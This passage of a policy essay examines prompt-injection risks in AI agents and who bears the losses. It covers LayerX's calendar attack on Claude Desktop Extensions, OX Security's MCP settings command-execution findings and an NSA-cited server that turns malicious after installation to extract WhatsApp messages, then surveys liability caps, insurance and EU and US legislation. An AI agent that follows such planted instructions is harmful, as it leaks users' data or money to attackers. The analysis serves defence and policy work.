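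AI can also reduce the engineering work by writing fixes, as Google's CodeMender does. That would not have helped much with the delays in fixing Devin and Claude Desktop Extensions, which seem to have had little to do with how long the code would take to write.

### Competition over permissions

Customers notice every day that an agent with more tools can do more work. LayerX's calendar attack on Desktop Extensions worked because Claude could pass an event's text to an extension with full control of the computer. According to LayerX, as reported in The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth*, Anthropic declined to fix this because it wanted Claude to combine extensions freely, and a fix would have made Claude less useful. Anthropic's public explanation is that users choose what to install and allow, which also leaves the wide permissions in place.

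Udo Schneider of the security company Trend Micro described a stricter rule to The Decoder. An agent should use no more than two of four capabilities at once:

- communicating with the outside world
- reading sensitive data
- processing content from untrusted sources
- storing information for the long term

A calendar assistant that reads private meetings and strangers' invitations already has the two capabilities the rule allows, so it couldn't also send an email or remember anything for next week. Schneider said that agents often use all four capabilities because this makes them more powerful.

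A developer that followed the rule alone would probably lose customers to one that didn't. Many Claude Code users have already chosen to let it run practically any command without asking. People who choose that convenience are unlikely to pay more for an agent that can do less.

The 2025 Second Thoughts essay *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* describes a similar problem at Microsoft. In Windows 95, any program could change any file. Closing off that access would have broken thousands of programs, so Microsoft moved its customers to a separate system, Windows NT, over many years. AI agents may be harder to secure, because engineers in 1995 already knew how to design a secure operating system, whereas the known ways of securing an agent either restrict what it can do or only make attacks harder.

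### The dispute over the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a standard way to connect AI programs to tools and data. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that have adopted it. The program that connects an agent to a particular tool is called a server, even when it runs on the user's own computer. One company may make the model, another the agent, and a third the server, while a separate project maintains the standard.

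An agent starts a server on the same computer by running a command from its settings. The security company OX Security found that in many products an outsider could get text into those settings and make the computer run any command they chose. In the coding tool Windsurf, planted instructions could do this without any action by the user. OX Security reports in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* (2026) that it ran commands on six live services this way. It also got a harmless test version of a malicious server into nine of the 11 online directories it tried.

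The larger figures in OX's title are a poor measure of how many people are at risk, because one developer can download the same software many times. OX's upper estimate of vulnerable installations is 200,000. OX also sells protection against these attacks.

OX asked Anthropic to change the official toolkits that developers use to build on MCP, for example by having them run only commands from an approved list. That would protect every product built with them. Anthropic declined, called the behaviour "expected", and told OX that developers are responsible for checking the text that reaches their settings. According to the blog flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, Anthropic updated its security guidance to recommend caution with this way of connecting but didn't change the code.

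According to the Model Context Protocol project's security policy, a server that runs on the user's computer already has much the same powers as the agent that started it, so a malicious server doesn't need a flaw to do damage. Anyone who wants to limit its powers has to isolate it. OX's results also weaken its proposal, because attackers could get round a list of approved commands in a product called Upsonic by adding extra instructions to an approved one.

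But the policy deals with a malicious server that somebody has chosen to run, while OX's complaint is that an outsider can choose the command. Preventing this was left to each product's developer, and developers had patched three of the ten affected products on OX's list. A safer default in the toolkits would have protected some of the others even if their developers had never heard of the problem, and developers who needed unrestricted commands could have turned the default off. Anthropic instead chose a warning, which is closer to Google's optional calendar setting.

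The US National Security Agency also thinks that MCP leaves too much to the companies that use it. Its *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) concluded that the protocol had spread faster than its security model had developed. A server that a user has approved can often change what it does without asking again. In one demonstration, researchers built a server that was harmless when installed but changed its instructions after its second use. It then made the agent hand over the user's WhatsApp messages, which the agent could reach through a different server.

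Each company in that example could blame the others. The WhatsApp server answered a request from an agent it trusted, the agent followed a tool's description, and the protocol didn't require a new approval. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, the July 2026 version of the standard still made authorisation optional for remote servers and only recommended that a person oversee an agent's use of tools.

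This resembles the phone network, where the standard let each company decide what counted as a right to a number. But many MCP products depend on the same official toolkits, so one change to a toolkit could protect all of them as they update, whereas phone companies had to adopt call signing one by one. *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that Anthropic gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, in December 2025, so Anthropic can no longer be expected to make every decision alone.

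### Who pays when an agent is hijacked?

Suppose an architecture firm uses an agent that reads its email and pays its invoices. A thief plants instructions in an email, and the agent sends $40,000 to the thief's account. If the bank can't recover the money, the firm has to seek compensation from the agent's developer or an insurer.

The contract will probably limit what the developer owes. OpenAI's standard terms for individuals in 2025, for example, capped its liability at $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Under a similar cap, if the architects had paid $2,400 in that period, they could recover at most 6% of their loss, and only if they could show that the developer was at fault.

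Developers also warn customers to watch their agents. Second Thoughts quotes a notice that Anthropic published with a data analysis feature in 2025. The notice acknowledged that attackers could trick Claude into sending out private information, and advised users to monitor Claude and stop it if it did something unexpected. The warning was accurate, but agents are useful largely because users don't have to watch them.

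These terms affect whether a developer has a financial reason to close a channel. Suppose 1,000 firms lose $40,000 each in a year, and closing the channel would cost the developer $15 million. The firms lose $40 million in total, but the cap limits what the developer owes to $2.4 million, so it has little reason to act. If a law removed the cap and courts made the developer pay half the losses, it would owe $20 million, and closing the channel would be cheaper than paying.

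Insurers may not push for safer AI agents. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion at that time. An insurer that covers hijacked agents has a reason to require safer settings before it sells a policy, and excluding the risk removes that reason.

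### European law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective software, including AI, even if they weren't careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products put on the market after that date. Companies can't use a contract to escape this liability, and an attacker's part in causing the harm doesn't reduce what they are liable for to the victim.

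The directive covers injuries, damage to private property and the loss of private data. If planted instructions made an assistant run a boiler until it damaged somebody's house, the owner might have a claim. The architects wouldn't, because the directive protects individuals and doesn't cover purely financial losses. It also doesn't cover a loss of privacy on its own, so the theft of someone's emails would usually fall outside it.

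The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in other kinds of claim, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for a new proposal.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act works through regulators instead of lawsuits. Its text set 11 September 2026 as the start date for reporting. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send more details within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available, but the reporting rules set no deadline for the fix itself.

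The main duties start on 11 December 2027 and include selling products with secure default settings. That could matter more than the reporting rules, since so many channels have stayed partly open because protections were optional. The act covers software that people install, but generally not services that run only on the web. It would probably cover a coding agent on a programmer's computer, but might not cover an assistant that people use only through a website.

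### American proposals

The US has no federal law specifically about who pays when an AI agent causes harm, so victims depend on ordinary contract and injury law. Several proposals would change this.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Two Democrats and a Republican released an outline of the bill in November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) emphasised civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and said that states could adopt stronger rules.

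The liability rule would help some victims of hijacking more than others. If the architects' agent sent malware to a client, the client would be a third party. The architects are the developer's customers, so the rule might not cover their $40,000. The rule would also put the cost on the company that made the model, even though another company may have built the agent and been better placed to prevent the attack. Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law, or mid-2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027.

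The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill senators introduced in 2025, would deal with customers more directly by making developers and deployers of AI systems liable for harm to businesses and consumers. Mondaq's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* explains that the bill would treat AI systems as products and ban user agreements that waive customers' rights. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a developer would be liable for an unreasonably dangerous product even if the developer had taken "all possible care". The exception is harm caused by a substantial modification of the system, and a developer might argue that adding another company's tools counts as one.

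In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill that would void any contract that moves a leading AI developer's liability onto another business. Under the bill, developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly liable, which generally means that a victim can collect the whole loss from any of them, and they then divide it according to their share of the blame. This would suit cases like the WhatsApp demonstration, where a victim couldn't easily tell which company had failed.

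*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would help third parties sue AI developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators of both parties have also called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, to give them more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

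The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits if they published information about how they trained and specified their models (VentureBeat, *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, 2025). This protection could encourage companies to disclose flaws that they may otherwise hide for fear of being sued. But it would also reduce the developer's expected penalties, so by the decision rule it would weaken the incentive to close a channel.

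### Have hijacked agents caused real losses?

There is little public evidence so far of large losses from AI agent exploits. Second Thoughts knew of no real attacks in 2025, apart from researchers' tests and occasional academic papers with hidden text meant to get a good review from AI tools. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by August 2026 criminals were developing tools to plant instructions for AI agents. The NSA describes several security problems in real MCP products, but some are researchers' demonstrations, and it gives no loss figures for any of them. No regulator or insurer appears to have published an estimate of losses for 2026.

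Losses could be larger than this suggests, because victims may not know why their agent misbehaved. The NSA found that many MCP products keep little or no log of what the agent did. The architects would see a payment to a stranger but might have no record that an email caused it, and their bank would probably count it as ordinary fraud.

If losses really are small, a developer can reasonably put off a fix that would make its agent much less useful, just as it was reasonable to leave calendars open while spam was rare. If losses grew, developers could also respond faster than phone companies, because each controls its own service and would hear from paying customers who had been robbed. Microsoft changed the next version of Windows within months of the Conficker worm, and an AI company could change a hosted assistant much sooner.

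On the other hand, customers may already depend on wide permissions by the time the losses are obvious. Microsoft delayed the AutoRun update for Windows XP users because device makers relied on the old behaviour, and companies are now building products that rely on MCP in the same way. Contracts also shield AI developers from most losses, so a rise in theft might not affect their decisions for some time.

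The record so far gives some support to both arguments. Most of the companies that had the image leak in 2023 closed it fairly quickly, and users lost little from the fix. Anthropic has declined to restrict how Desktop Extensions work together or which commands MCP can run. Either restriction would remove abilities that customers or developers use.
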